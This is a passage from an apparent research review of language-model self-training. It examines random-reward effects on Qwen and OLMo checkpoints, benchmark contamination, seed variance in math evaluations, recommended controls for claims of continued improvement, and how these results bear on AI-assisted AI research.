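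*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) tested whether luck in which answers got rewarded could explain why models respond differently to random rewards. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from pretraining and one from the later mid-training stage, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes still differed, so the cause must lie in what each checkpoint had already learned. The result also means that a whole model family can't simply be classed as responsive or unresponsive to random rewards.

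The same study replaced the questions with random text. Training on this text brought little improvement when it contained no hint of the task, but the mid-training checkpoint responded differently when the instruction and template markers stayed in place. These results fit the idea that training with random rewards draws out behaviour the model already has, rather than teaching it to solve particular problems.

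These results bear on saturation because training needs to draw out behaviour of this kind only once. A model that learns the answer format, or starts to reason in its most effective style, will improve a lot early in training and then stop improving. Some runs may show this pattern even with a poor verifier. An early gain from a self-rewarding or majority-vote loop on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the model judged its answers well, unless the researchers also report a run with random rewards.

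Still, this can't be the general reason self-training saturates. GPT-J, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 showed the same shrinking gains in the experiments with known answers, and random rewards have had little effect on Llama models.

### Whether Qwen had seen the test problems

If a benchmark's problems were in a model's pretraining data (contamination), the model's score partly measures memory. Researchers can test for this by giving the model part of a problem's text and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct 3.8%.

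This is strong evidence that the Qwen model had seen many of the problems, but not that it had memorised their answers. Tests on an uncontaminated benchmark provide better evidence. There, as one would expect, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Contamination alone doesn't fully explain why scores rise with training, because a model that had memorised the answers should have scored well beforehand. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the model had stored the answers but usually didn't use them, and that training with meaningless rewards shifts it from reasoning to recall. The paper analyses the model's layers to test this idea. If the idea is right, a rising score could hide a loss of reasoning ability that would show up only on problems the model hadn't seen.

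Several self-training results discussed earlier, including those of Shafayat and colleagues and of Chen, Zheng and colleagues, come from Qwen2.5-Math models tested on MATH. Contamination makes the size of their gains uncertain. It has less effect on comparisons between training methods, since each method starts from the same model with the same memorised answers. Memorised answers would not produce the collapse under majority voting, for example.

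### How much scores vary by chance

Many claims of improvement rest on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the words the model samples. Pass@1 varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and AMC 2023, which has 40. One more correct answer on AIME raises the score by 3.3 points.

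Suppose a model gains 3 points on AIME between two rounds, and single evaluations have a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two single evaluations then has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the gain could easily be chance. With ten evaluations of the model from each round, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, but a 3-point gain still can't be clearly distinguished from zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size.

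Changing the sampling temperature also changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same evaluation on five computer clusters changed one model's AIME score by up to 8 points. These figures don't include the variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by repeating the training.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models under the same conditions. Most of these models had been trained with online reinforcement learning rather than in rounds, but the same statistical problems apply to both methods. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks over the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model. In the new tests, the starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these improvements was significant. Of the models trained from the same starting point, only DeepScaleR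 improved robustly across benchmarks.

Models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better. The table gives their mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 ± 1.8 | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 3.4 |
| LIMR | 76.5 ± 0.4 | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |
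| Oat-Zero | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.9 ± 0.1 | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 |

The gains on MATH-500 are far larger than the noise. On AIME 2024, LIMR gained 10 points and Oat-Zero gained 7, but neither gain carried over to AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older benchmark. Contamination would produce the same pattern, and a difference in difficulty might too, since the starting model also scored much lower on the newer test.

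Training on solutions written by larger models carried over better. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Singh and colleagues had found the same advantage for outside solutions with PaLM 2.

Hochlehnert and colleagues did not find that reinforcement learning consistently reduced pass@k, but they tested only up to k = 10, far below the values at which Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones. Their results still show that the gain from training can depend on k. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's advantage over its starting model was 9.0 points at k = 1 and only 0.2 at k = 10. For s1.1-7B, which trained on a larger model's solutions, the advantage grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. Results from two models on 30 problems are only suggestive, but they are what we would expect if reinforcement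 learning mainly made existing solutions more frequent, while training on another model's solutions added new ones.

### Controls for a claim of continued improvement

Five checks would rule out most of the alternative explanations for a model that appears to keep improving over rounds:

- Compare the full loop with a single round that uses the same total compute. If one large round does as well, the improvement came from more samples or longer training, and repeating the cycle added nothing.
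- Repeat the training with several seeds, and evaluate each resulting model several times. Averaging repeated evaluations of one model leaves the luck of that training run in the result.
- Report pass@k at large k as well as pass@1, for the starting model and for every round.
- Test on unfamiliar tasks, including problems published after the model's pretraining data was collected.
- Choose the stopping round on separate problems. If ten equally good checkpoints each take AIME once, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of them will on average appear 7.7 points better than it is.

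For Qwen models, training with random rewards is a useful sixth check, and so is repeating the experiment on another model family.

Of the papers behind the headline claims, *Beyond Human Data* comes closest to this standard. It includes a single-round comparison, pass@k curves and tests on unfamiliar tasks, but no repeated training runs. Its claims are also among the more modest and have needed the least revision.

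### Self-training and AI that builds AI

Claims made in 2026 that AI is starting to build AI concern AI-assisted research rather than closed self-training loops. Chen and colleagues describe an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which reports that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, but that choosing which research problems to pursue remained a bottleneck. Models in this research write code and run experiments alongside people, who can bring in new data, change the training method and test the results against the outside world. A closed loop has a fixed method and often a fixed set of problems, so its plateau after a few rounds is weak evidence of how far AI-assisted research can go. Progress in that research also doesn't show that closed loops have stopped saturating. The code figure comes from the company itself and measures Claude's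 share of the code, not how much faster the models improve. Chen and colleagues also note that outsiders can see only what the laboratories choose to publish about this work.
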